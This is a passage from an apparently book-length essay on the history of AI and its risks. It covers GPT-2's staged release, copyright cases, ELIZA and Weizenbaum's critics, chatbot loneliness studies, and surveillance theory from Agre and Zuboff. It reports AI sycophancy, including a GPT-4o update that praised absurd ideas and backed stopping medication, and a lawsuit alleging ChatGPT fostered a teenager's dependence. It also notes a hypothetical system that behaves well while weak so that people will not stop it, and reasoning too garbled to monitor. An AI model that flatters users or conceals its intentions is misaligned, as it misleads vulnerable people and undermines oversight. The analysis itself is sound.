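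GPT-2 brought AI developers closer to Dahl's concern with the volume of machine writing. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019. It had learned from about eight million web pages and could continue a prompt for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse or spam. It released the model in stages, starting with a version of 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November.

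By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, either because the delay had prevented harm or because there was little harm to prevent. The delay was also easy to get round. In August two recent computer science graduates had published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, while its defenders said that a laboratory ought to practise caution before it had a model that needed it.

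Holding a model back for safety also keeps it under its owner's control. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the next model, only as a service on its own computers, and did not publish the weights (the parameters) of another language model until August 2025. It gave preventing misuse and earning income as reasons for offering GPT-3 as a service. Income also motivates the owners of the writing machine in Dahl's story.

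The flood came after ChatGPT was released. In February 2023 the American science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions because it had received about 500 machine-written stories that month, along with some 700 from people. Its editor, Neil Clarke, found the machine-written ones bad and easy to spot. Unlike Knipe's customers, he bought none of them, but they still took time he needed for human writers. That September Amazon limited authors using its self-publishing service to three new books a day.

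### The books inside the machine

Dahl did not foresee that writing machines would learn from other people's writing. Knipe builds his from a dictionary, some rules and a folder of plots, so he owes other writers nothing when he starts, and he pays them only to stop competing. Language models learned from text that included books still in copyright, and their developers mostly did not ask or pay the authors.

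Lem came closer, since the machines that write *The Girl* have first taken in all of Dostoevsky's fiction, his *Diary of a Writer* and the scholarship about him. Lem was also right about translation, though perhaps by luck. The transformer, the design used in GPT-2 and its successors, comes from a 2017 paper by Google researchers who tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. But Dostoevsky was long dead and out of copyright, and Lem did not ask what a living author might be owed.

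American law had been moving towards letting computers copy works without permission. Around 2016, the law professor James Grimmelmann observed in his article *Copyright for Literate Robots* that courts had concluded, almost by accident, that "reading by robots doesn't count". Copying by a person could be infringement, but courts tended to treat bulk copying by a computer for its own processing as fair use, the American exception that allows some unauthorised copying.

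Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, tested that view when they sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. He also ruled that Anthropic's downloading and keeping of more than seven million copies from pirate libraries was not fair use. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 works, or roughly $3,000 each, which is four times the legal minimum of $750 per work and a fiftieth of the maximum for wilful infringement. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval on 25 September, which allowed the lawyers to notify authors and publishers and collect their claims.

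The payment compensates for piracy, not for competition from the model, and it gives nothing to writers of fan fiction, whose unpaid stories developers have also copied. Alsup dismissed the fear of competition, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Two days after his ruling, in a case that thirteen authors had brought against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court wrote that he thought this a poor comparison, because a model lets one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors had offered almost no evidence that this was harming their sales.

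### Readers compare the machine with trained writers

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon supplied some evidence of that kind later that year in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). They had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and writers from graduate creative writing programmes imitate fifty award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 159 readers, some of them experts, chose between paired passages without knowing who or what had written them.

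At first the AI systems worked only from a prompt. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of individual authors. The table gives the experts' verdicts as odds ratios, with numbers below 1 favouring the human writers and numbers above 1 favouring the machine.

| How the system worked | Faithful to the author's style | Quality of the writing |
|---|---|---|
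| From a prompt alone | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| After fine-tuning on the author's books | 8.16 | 1.87 |

When the machine was given only a prompt, experts strongly preferred the human passages, while other readers were divided. After fine-tuning, readers preferred the machine's passages, by a wide margin on style and a much smaller one on quality. The best detection software flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The researchers attributed much of the change to the fine-tuned passages having fewer clichés and other habits of machine prose. A Hemingway button like the one on Knipe's machine is therefore possible, but the machine has to be trained on Hemingway's books.

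Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author. The researchers calculated that this was 99.7 percent less than a professional writer's usual pay, which implies a fee of about $27,000. Their calculation leaves out the work of turning raw output into a publishable book, and a 450-word passage can't show whether a machine can sustain a novel. The human writers were also imitating someone else, which most novelists don't do. Dahl's rich novelist signs because the machine writes better than she does in her own books, but the experiment did not compare a machine with novelists writing their own work.

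### Writing that people cannot follow

Lem's last stage has only faint counterparts so far, in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained to reason by rewarding correct answers, without first showing it worked examples. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. This matters because many safety researchers hope to catch misaligned behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. The reasoning became easier to read, but the model did slightly worse on tests.

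## Weizenbaum's ELIZA and the belief that a program understands

Unlike the readers in Dahl's story, who do not know that a machine writes their novels, many of the people who typed messages to ELIZA at MIT in the mid-1960s knew it was a program, and some of them confided in it anyway. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, came to see this as a danger that had little to do with how clever the machine was.

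### How ELIZA made its replies

A user typed a message on an electric typewriter connected to a distant computer, and ELIZA typed a reply. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the method in detail because he wanted readers to see how simple it was. The program scans each message for keywords. A separate file, the script, lists the keywords, with patterns for splitting up a sentence and templates for turning the pieces into a reply. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to do most of the talking.

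One line from Weizenbaum's sample conversation goes through the rules like this.

| What ELIZA does | Result |
|---|---|
| Reads the message | Well, my boyfriend made me come here. |
| Drops the words before the comma, which include no keyword | my boyfriend made me come here |
| Swaps "my" for "your" and "me" for "you" | your boyfriend made you come here |
| Splits the sentence at "your" | (nothing) + your + boyfriend made you come here |
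| Fills in the template "your" + third piece | YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE |

The keyword here is "my". ELIZA first tries a pattern that requires a family member later in the sentence, but the script's family words don't include "boyfriend". It then moves on to a pattern that fits any sentence containing "your". The next time that pattern fits, ELIZA will use a different template, which keeps it from repeating itself too soon.

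ELIZA's script ranks some keywords above others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", because Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind. ELIZA therefore replies with a question about who that is. The script gives its highest rank, 50, to "computer" and "machine", so a user who mentions either is likely to get a question about whether computers worry them.

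ELIZA's most impressive reply comes from a trick for messages that contain no keyword. Whenever "my" is the top-ranked keyword in a message, the program also makes a second reply and stores it for later. Near the end of the sample conversation, after some remarks about a frightened father, the user types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA finds no keyword, so it prints the stored reply, "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you ..." It would have printed the same question after any other message without a keyword, even though the question looks like a therapist's insight.

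Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can plausibly pretend to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the doctor says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the doctor has a reason for asking. A user who assumes the same of ELIZA credits the program with understanding it lacks.

### Confiding in the machine

Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Others knew it was a program and still confided in it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, exchanged a few messages with it and then asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording conversations so he could examine them, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. A popular version, which Seton Hill University reproduces, combines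 the two incidents, so that the secretary is outraged about the logs.

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its words sound human. *The Limits of Computation*, an article by the digital humanities scholar David Berry, quotes Douglas Hofstadter, who defined the effect in 1995 as people reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into words that a computer has strung together.

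Weizenbaum had hoped to study this tendency. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Jeff Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built the program to study how people interpret what they read, and that its fame as a chatbot defeated that purpose. The 1966 paper supports Shrager's account, since it proposes experiments in which researchers would gradually worsen ELIZA's answers and see when people stopped believing in a human partner. Weizenbaum also pointed out that people who make important decisions from computer output have to judge its credibility, just as ELIZA's users did, and warned that "a certain danger lurks there."

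Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford who had worked briefly with Weizenbaum, wrote his own program, also called Doctor. In 1966 he and two colleagues suggested that a computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. McCorduck (2020), in *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, recalls Colby's reasoning that patients in state psychiatric hospitals were lucky to see a therapist once a month, so a machine available at any time would be better than what they had.

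Pamela McCorduck, then an assistant at Stanford, also watched the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov try Colby's program. Yershov typed that he was tired from travelling and being away from home. The program asked about his family, and in front of other people he told it about his worries over his wife and children. McCorduck believed she had seen a connection between two minds. She sided with Colby in his long feud with Weizenbaum, which was partly about who deserved credit for the program. But her story illustrates Weizenbaum's point at least as well, because Yershov confided in a machine despite his expertise.

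### Judgement and a human life

Weizenbaum fled Nazi Germany with his parents at 13. In an interview quoted in *Judging Computation*, he said that the behaviour of German academics under Hitler weighed on him, and that he could not sit by and watch MIT behave the same way. *Computer Power and Human Reason* is a moral argument, although readers have often taken it for a prediction that computers would fail.

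Weizenbaum set no upper limit on how intelligent a computer might become. He accepted that computers could make legal decisions and psychiatric judgements, sometimes perhaps correctly, but thought they should not be given these tasks because they would reach their answers "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He argued that people learn what grief or trust is by growing up among other people, while a computer has to acquire its knowledge differently, so even a brilliant one would remain alien to some human concerns. He also distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires a person who can answer for the result. Without such a person, a patient or defendant has nobody to argue with about what the machine decided.

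In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan reduced the book to a short argument. As he summarized it, Weizenbaum held that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because some human experience cannot be put into language. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that need such understanding. Buchanan objected that the first premise is hard to apply, since elections, for example, rightly treat voters as anonymous. He also thought that Weizenbaum's rule against research with irreversible and partly unforeseeable effects would forbid almost anything interesting. He preferred programs that could show their reasoning to a manager who was able and willing to overrule them.

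The Nobel-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) agreed with one part of the argument, that compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of having been human, which he summed up as having shared love. He thought this was reason enough to leave moral decisions to people, and that the book weakened the case by also claiming that nobody could ever understand the brain. His reasoning is also a problem for some human judges, who may have learned very little compassion from their lives.

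### McCarthy's "unreasonable book"

John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, was much harsher. His review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), called the work "moralistic and incoherent". In it he attributed five main points to Weizenbaum:

1. Computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people.
2. There are tasks that computers should not be programmed to do.
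3. Science has led people to a wrong view of the world and life.
4. Science is not the sole or even the main source of knowledge.
5. Certain people and institutions are bad.

Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, accepted only the second without qualification. He quoted his own statement that he saw no limit to machine intelligence, which contradicts the first. He said he objected only to treating science, or any other system of thought, as the one legitimate view of the world. He also resented McCarthy's repeated suggestion that his views came from the New Left, the radical politics of the 1960s.

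McCarthy made a stronger point when he warned that "both vehement and vague" moralising invites authoritarian abuse. Weizenbaum had called some kinds of research obscene, and if a university acted on that judgment, someone would have to decide which research counted. Weizenbaum replied that people do not need experts to tell them what is right. This does not answer the objection, because two researchers can consult their consciences and disagree.

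Their most useful disagreement was over therapy. McCarthy thought that treatment by a computer would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science was advanced enough to do so. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, but does terrible harm. He feared that a patient treated by a machine would come to see himself as an object, and he refused to call that a cure. He was right that a falling symptom score can leave out something important. But he gave no evidence that machine therapy would do this harm, and didn't say what he would offer Colby's patients in the meantime.

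In a September message, Weizenbaum (1976) noted that Lederberg had revised his review, apparently partly in response to Weizenbaum's comments, but that McCarthy seemed disinclined to change anything.

### Dick's test for empathy

Philip K. Dick had already written a novel about how to distinguish people from machines that talk like them. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), Rick Deckard hunts androids that have escaped from slavery on Mars. They are intelligent and look human, so conversation alone does not give them away. Deckard uses the Voigt-Kampff test, which measures blushing and tiny movements of the eye muscles while he describes scenes of cruelty, mostly to animals. The test assumes that androids can learn the right answers but cannot have the right emotional reaction quickly enough.

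Rachael Rosen's manufacturer almost persuades Deckard that she is a human with an unusual upbringing, which would make the test worthless. As he packs up, he remarks that his briefcase is made of human baby hide. The test instruments register the expected horror in her, but a fraction of a second late, which reveals that she is an android.

The police know that the test has another weakness. Some psychiatrists suspect that a small group of people with blunted emotions would fail it, and a bounty hunter who relied on it would kill them. Deckard later meets Phil Resch, a colleague who kills so coldly that Deckard takes him for an android, but the test shows that Resch is human. Deckard then tests himself and discovers that he feels empathy for some androids, a serious handicap in his job.

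Dick made the fear explicit in "The Android and the Human", a 1972 speech in Vancouver. He began with the old habit of treating objects as alive and suggested that machines were starting to deserve it while people were becoming more like objects. He used "android" to mean, among other things, a person whom others have turned into a means to their ends and whose behaviour they can predict. He admired young people who cheated and disobeyed, because a state cannot easily use people it cannot predict. Weizenbaum feared much the same change, but he thought it would come from people accepting the computer as a model of themselves, while Dick blamed power more directly.

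Dick was wise to have Deckard's Voigt-Kampff test measure more than words. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues compared answers by ChatGPT and by doctors to 195 medical questions from a public internet forum. Health professionals, who did not know who had written each answer, rated 45 percent of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against fewer than 5 percent of the doctors'. A Voigt-Kampff test that used only text would therefore have mistaken the chatbot for a human and the doctors for androids. The doctors were volunteers writing short replies online, so the study does not show how they treat patients in person.

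### Misleading people without a goal

Before 2020, technical safety writers mostly discussed deception as a strategy, as in Bostrom's example of a system that behaves well while weak so that people will not stop it. Such a system needs a goal and some grasp of what people believe. ELIZA had neither. It worked from a list of keywords, so inspecting it would have revealed no hidden intentions.

Weizenbaum intended ELIZA to mislead. He wrote in 1966 that one of its main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. In a 1962 article quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he had proposed scoring the author of an "artificially intelligent" program on the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by how long they took to catch on.

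Language models can learn to flatter users even if the model isn't scheming and the developer doesn't want to fool anyone. Developers use people's ratings of answers in post-training, and people often prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them, so training can teach a model to agree. Researchers call this sycophancy. It is the same fault as that of the racing boat in its lagoon, except that the score is approval and the intended purpose is help. Sycophancy is one of the clearest cases in which Weizenbaum's concern and the specification problem occur together.

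OpenAI provided a public example on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted replies in which the model praised absurd business ideas and supported someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard tests looked good and a sample of users liked the new version. None of the tests that could stop a release specifically measured sycophancy.

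### Loneliness, dependence and benefit

The best-known experiment on chatbots and loneliness came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in March 2025. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups for four weeks. The groups differed in whether ChatGPT answered in text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging one, and in whether participants discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and on average participants used it for little longer than that.

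People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Voice initially seemed slightly better than text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. On average, participants were a little less lonely after four weeks, though they also socialised less. There was no group without a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

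Colby's idea of therapy by computer has found more support in a clinical trial. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They reported in 2025 that after four weeks, symptoms among users with depression had fallen by 51 percent on average, considerably more than among people on a waiting list, the comparison Colby cared about. The trial does not show that Therabot is as good as a human therapist, and staff monitored its messages, a safeguard few users of ordinary chatbots can count on.

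Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that short conversations with a general companion program also reduced loneliness, about as much as talking to another person did, and that feeling heard explained much of the effect. Weizenbaum had described part of this in 1966. He wrote that when people assume their partner has a reason for its replies, the assumption has "a crucial psychological utility" whether or not it is realistic, because it helps them keep feeling heard and understood.

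Whether the benefit lasts is less certain. In trials with 3,532 people, reported in December 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment, but a month of conversations brought no discernible improvement in psychological and social health.

Flattery makes this harder for users to notice. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. A January 2026 study by Anthropic researchers of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude found that only about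 one in 1,300 showed a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, but users tended to rate conversations with such risks more favourably than others. The figure counts conversations that a model classified as risky, not confirmed cases of harm.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people.

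The gravest allegations come from the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot encouraged his dependence, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had bypassed its safeguards and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. He died two weeks before the over-flattering update, so the case concerns the ordinary version of GPT-4o, which had passed OpenAI's tests for release.

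### What Weizenbaum did not expect

In 1966 Weizenbaum outlined a better ELIZA that would remember what users told it, work out what they believed and notice when they contradicted themselves. He expected conversations with it to "often turn into arguments". He assumed that a program that understood more would disagree more, but the over-flattering GPT-4o understood far more than ELIZA did and hardly argued. ELIZA was a research program and nobody made money when its users came back, whereas a company with a commercial chatbot has a reason to please its users.

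Weizenbaum also had some faith that explaining a program would dispel the belief that it understands. He wrote that once somebody explains a program, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks that he could have written it himself. His secretary's behaviour already suggested that explanation would not always work. Language models can't be explained in the same sense, because nobody can read through their parameters as Weizenbaum's readers could read through ELIZA's script.

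The larger change is in what the programs can do. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a human character, and ELIZA 23 percent of the time. Gonçalves (*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, 2025) traces the common complaint that such tests only measure gullibility to Weizenbaum's influence, and considers it unfair to Turing. The gap between the two programs supports him, since gullible judges would have had trouble telling either one from a person.

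Weizenbaum later argued, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), that absolute understanding is impossible for people as well as machines, and that whether an understanding is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation. By that standard, a chatbot that correctly explains a hospital letter has understood it well enough. ELIZA deserved almost no credit for understanding, but a current model deserves some, and users have to work out how much. Someone who has seen it answer ten legal questions correctly has fair reason to trust it with the eleventh, but hardly any reason to think it cares how the case turns out.

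## Agre and Zuboff on surveillance as the danger

When Joseph Weizenbaum proposed recording people's conversations with ELIZA, they accused him of spying. Most computer systems since then have routinely recorded what their users do. Two American scholars thought the danger lay in these records and in what organisations do to get them. In both their accounts, the machines do roughly what their owners want. Philip Agre wrote in the 1990s, mostly about workplaces. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor at Harvard Business School, reached a much larger audience in 2019 with a book about Google, Facebook and their imitators.

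### Work rearranged for the computer

In an autobiographical chapter, Agre (1997) recalled earning his doctorate at MIT's AI Laboratory, where a foundation that supported military research paid for his first five years. He also read a good deal of philosophy and literary theory, and came to think that the field was stuck. He noticed that engineers who build a computer system for a hospital or a warehouse usually start by describing what people do there, so the finished system contains a theory of the work it is meant to help with.

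Agre's *Surveillance and capture* (1994) contrasts two ways of thinking about privacy. In the surveillance model, which comes from experience of secret police, somebody watches people, usually in secret, and tries not to disturb what they are doing. In the capture model, an organisation rearranges an activity so that a computer can follow it as it happens. This doesn't require secrecy, because people do much of the recording themselves when they scan a barcode or swipe a card. The Washington Post's *He predicted the dark side of the Internet 30 years ago* (2021) credits Agre with foreseeing that many organisations would collect such data for many purposes, with no single Big Brother in charge.

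Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, divided capture into five stages and illustrated them with a library, but they apply equally well to a parcel firm. In a July 1994 newsletter archived by Elon University, Agre described trucking companies that could record what their trucks did on the road.

| Stage | What the designer does | In a parcel firm |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Reduces the work to basic things and actions | Parcels, vans, addresses; load, drive, scan, hand over, photograph |
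| Articulation | Writes a grammar of permitted sequences | Load, drive, scan, then either hand over or photograph and leave |
| Imposition | Gets people to work in those sequences | Drivers must follow the steps on a handheld device |
| Instrumentation | Installs the means of recording each step | Barcodes, scanners, satellite tracking |
| Elaboration | Finds further uses for the records | Route planning, bonuses, discipline, marketing |

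"Grammar" here is a technical term for a set of rules that generates every permitted sequence and no others. Researchers had founded AI partly on the mathematics of such grammars.

Suppose a driver knows that the woman at number 12 works nights, so he leaves her parcel with a neighbour and scans it afterwards, at the end of the street. The grammar does not allow the sequence load, drive, hand over, scan, so the computer records an error. The firm can add a rule about neighbours, which means more design work and another screen for every driver, or it can forbid the favour. Forbidding it changes the job before anyone has looked at a record, so a privacy law that limited who could read the records would not reverse the change.

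Agre did not think capture was always bad, since the records can improve advice and quality as well as help a boss watch people. But the more structure a system imposes, the more it can do and the more it burdens the people who have to supply that structure. In the 1994 newsletter he looked for alternatives in Scandinavia, where workers helped design the systems they would use. He noted that some of the better designs came from users who had the power to reject a system.

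Public employees in West Virginia resisted a health-tracking app, Go365, in 2018. The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism* describes how those who failed to earn 3,000 points in a year were to pay a penalty of $25 a month and face higher insurance deductibles. Anger about the app helped start a teachers' strike, although pay and the cost of insurance were larger issues. The state made the scheme voluntary before the strike began and later dropped it. A parcel driver who works alone and is easy to replace would have found it harder to refuse such an app.

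### When the computer can guess

Agre's account is out of date in one respect. In 2001 he allowed that a designer could avoid imposing a grammar by having the computer guess from rough signs. One experimental display treated a passer-by's turned head as interest in whatever was on the screen. Agre thought this was fine while mistakes were harmless, but he expected a system to fail annoyingly if it had to guess when a meeting had started or which agenda item people had reached. Language models now summarise meetings by topic even though nobody has followed a script. Organisations can infer much of what they once had to impose, so they can record an activity without rearranging it as much.

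The pressure to conform can still return later. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a lecture on the blog Pluralistic, the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow describes Amazon delivery drivers whose vans contain AI cameras that track their eyes and deduct points for looking in the wrong direction. Gaze direction is only a rough sign of attention, but once points depend on it, drivers have a reason to look wherever they won't lose any. Agre had seen a mild version of this with the display. When people realised it was responding to their heads, they wanted to know which movements counted.

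The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze had described a similar change in a short essay, *Postscript on Societies of Control* (Deleuze, 1990). Michel Foucault had written about societies that discipline people in a series of enclosed places, which Deleuze lists as the family, the school, the barracks, the factory, sometimes the hospital and possibly the prison. Deleuze argued that a looser kind of control, which needs no walls, was replacing this discipline. He borrowed an example from his collaborator Félix Guattari, a city where an electronic card opens every door but may stop working on a given day or between certain hours. For Deleuze, the barrier matters less than the computer that tracks where everyone is. Agre later made much the same point about wireless devices, which let a hospital or an employer organise what people do at home or in a restaurant. Deleuze's essay is more of a sketch,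 and does not explain, as Agre's five stages do, how the computer comes to recognise what people are doing.

### From predicting people to steering them

Agre wrote mostly about organisations that record their own work, while Zuboff wrote about firms that record everybody. In *Big Other*, Zuboff (2015) described a new economy that profits from recording, predicting and steering behaviour, which she called surveillance capitalism. She compared Google's place in it to that of General Motors in the age of the large managed corporation. Her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* came out in 2019, and *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (Zuboff, 2019) gave a shorter version of the argument.

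Google's search engine had always recorded what people typed and clicked. The company first treated these logs as waste, then used them to improve its results, which benefited the people who had supplied the data. In 2001, after the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue, so Google began using the logs to match advertisements to the people most likely to click on them. Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for the data a firm collects beyond what it needs to improve its service. The firm turns this surplus into "prediction products", estimates of what people will do, and sells them to advertisers. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

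Zuboff argues that competition for better predictions then pushes firms to collect more data, and more kinds of it. They record more people for longer. They also expand from the web into cars, homes and bodies, and from what people buy to the tone of their voices. Eventually, she argues, firms discover that they can predict behaviour most reliably by causing it.

Influencing people's behavior can make it easier to predict. Suppose each of 1,000 people has an even chance of eating at a certain restaurant. A forecaster who knows only that will be right about 500 times. If a phone game leads these people past the door and raises the chance to 90 percent, a forecaster who predicts "yes" for everyone will be right about 900 times without knowing anything more about them. Zuboff's own example is *Pokémon Go*, which guided players to shops and restaurants that had paid for the visits.

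Zuboff rejected the comparison with Big Brother. A totalitarian state wants to change what people believe, whereas in her account these firms do not care what people believe as long as their behaviour is profitable. Her remedy was for democracies to restrict this economic system or outlaw parts of it, which she thought possible because people had created it. But she saw an obstacle that industrial reformers had not faced. They could put pressure on firms as workers and customers, while Google's customers are advertisers and its users mostly supply the raw material.

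Stuart Russell described almost the same mechanism that year in *Human Compatible*. He wrote that an algorithm that chooses what people see on social media, and learns to maximise clicks, can succeed by learning what each person likes or by changing people to make them more predictable. Russell treated this as a specification problem, a result nobody had asked for, whereas Zuboff treated it as the business model. A machine that respected users' preferences would solve the problem as Russell described it, but a firm that makes its money by changing those preferences has little reason to use one.

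### Capitalism, monopoly and sales talk

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, admired Zuboff's early articles on the subject but disliked the book. According to the subtitle of his review, *Capitalism's New Clothes* (Morozov, 2019), she emphasises surveillance at the expense of capitalism. He objected to her treating the data firms as a departure from a healthier system. Zuboff does hold up as a model an older capitalism in which firms needed people as employees and customers, with Henry Ford's five-dollar day as its symbol, though Ford's workers might have viewed the arrangement less favourably.

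The example of the parcel firm supports Morozov's objection. The firm sells no predictions, so a ban on trading in behavioural surplus would not change the driver's situation. It records him to get more deliveries for the same wage, which employers wanted long before computers. But an objection to capitalism in general gives legislators little to act on, while a parliament could at least vote on Zuboff's narrower target. Nor does the general objection explain why governments outside the market want the same data.

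Doctorow made a different objection in a short book in 2020. He agreed that the big technology firms were dangerous, but thought Zuboff had believed their advertising. Doctorow, in *How to destroy surveillance capitalism?*, argued that what they tell advertisers about their powers of persuasion is sales literature, and that large sales do not prove that a product works. This is a fair criticism of some of Zuboff's evidence. She quotes the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, who said that even if the technology changed the behaviour of only five percent of people, those people had done something they otherwise would not have done. He was describing a system his own company had designed. (Charles Stross, another science fiction writer critical of targeted advertising, worried more about its power to hold people's attention.)

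According to Doctorow, what passes for mind control is mostly firms showing nappies to people who are already likely to buy them, or helping fraudsters find desperate people. Above all, he argued, the firms rely on their dominance. He put Google's share of web searches at more than 86 percent. If Google's top results gave the wrong length for the Brooklyn Bridge, he argued, most people who looked it up would believe them, and Google would not need to know anything about those people. He wanted governments to break up the large firms. In a summary for Boing Boing (2020), he added that Apple's sole control over which apps run on an iPhone had let the Chinese government order it to remove privacy apps. In Schneier on Security's *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he thought Zuboff and Doctorow were both right.

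Doctorow's dismissal of steering goes too far in one case, which he has mocked himself. He recalls in Pluralistic that Facebook enrolled 61 million users in an experiment on voter turnout without their consent. In 2010 it showed most of them a reminder to vote that included pictures of friends who said they had voted. The researchers estimated that the messages, directly and through friends, produced about 340,000 extra votes. That is a little over half a percent of the users, which is far from mind control, but a company could decide a close election by sending the reminder only to one party's supporters. The total was large because one company could reach so many people, which also supports Doctorow's argument about monopoly.

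### Surveillance as a threat and as a remedy

Technical safety researchers were also writing about surveillance by then. In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. It warned that AI could analyse data about whole populations and cheaply produce propaganda aimed at individuals, and that the danger was greatest in authoritarian states.

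The report makes part of its case with a short story. A man angry about corruption writes long complaints online and orders materials for smoke bombs to use at a protest. A police officer arrives at his office because a system for predicting civil disorder has flagged him. When he objects, the officer replies that nobody can argue with 99.9 percent accuracy.

It is easy to argue with. If ten people in a city of ten million are planning violence, and the system is right 99.9 percent of the time about both the guilty and the innocent, it will probably flag all ten. It will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, roughly a thousand for each real plotter. A government that mainly wants to frighten protesters may not mind so many false accusations.

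Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, published in Oxford that August, named "robust totalitarianism" among the extreme risks of AI. Dafoe feared that lie detection, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could let rulers hold power without much cooperation from the public. Zuboff worried about companies that democracies had failed to regulate, while Dafoe was more worried that a regime could become impossible to remove by election or protest.

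In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considered surveillance as a protection. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been useful or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use it, ordinary policing would come too late. The paper's extreme remedy is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts human officers to anything suspicious in the recordings.

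Bostrom did not recommend building this system now, and acknowledged that a despot could misuse it. He argued that if such a technology exists, and nothing else can stop it from spreading, survival may require near-total surveillance. The argument is hard to fault if both conditions hold, but nobody can tell in advance whether they will, and the system could be abused from the first day. The tags would also have to distinguish a person making a weapon from one repairing a boiler. A system as accurate as the one in the story would flag about eight million innocent people worldwide each time it checked everybody.

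### How much a personal profile adds

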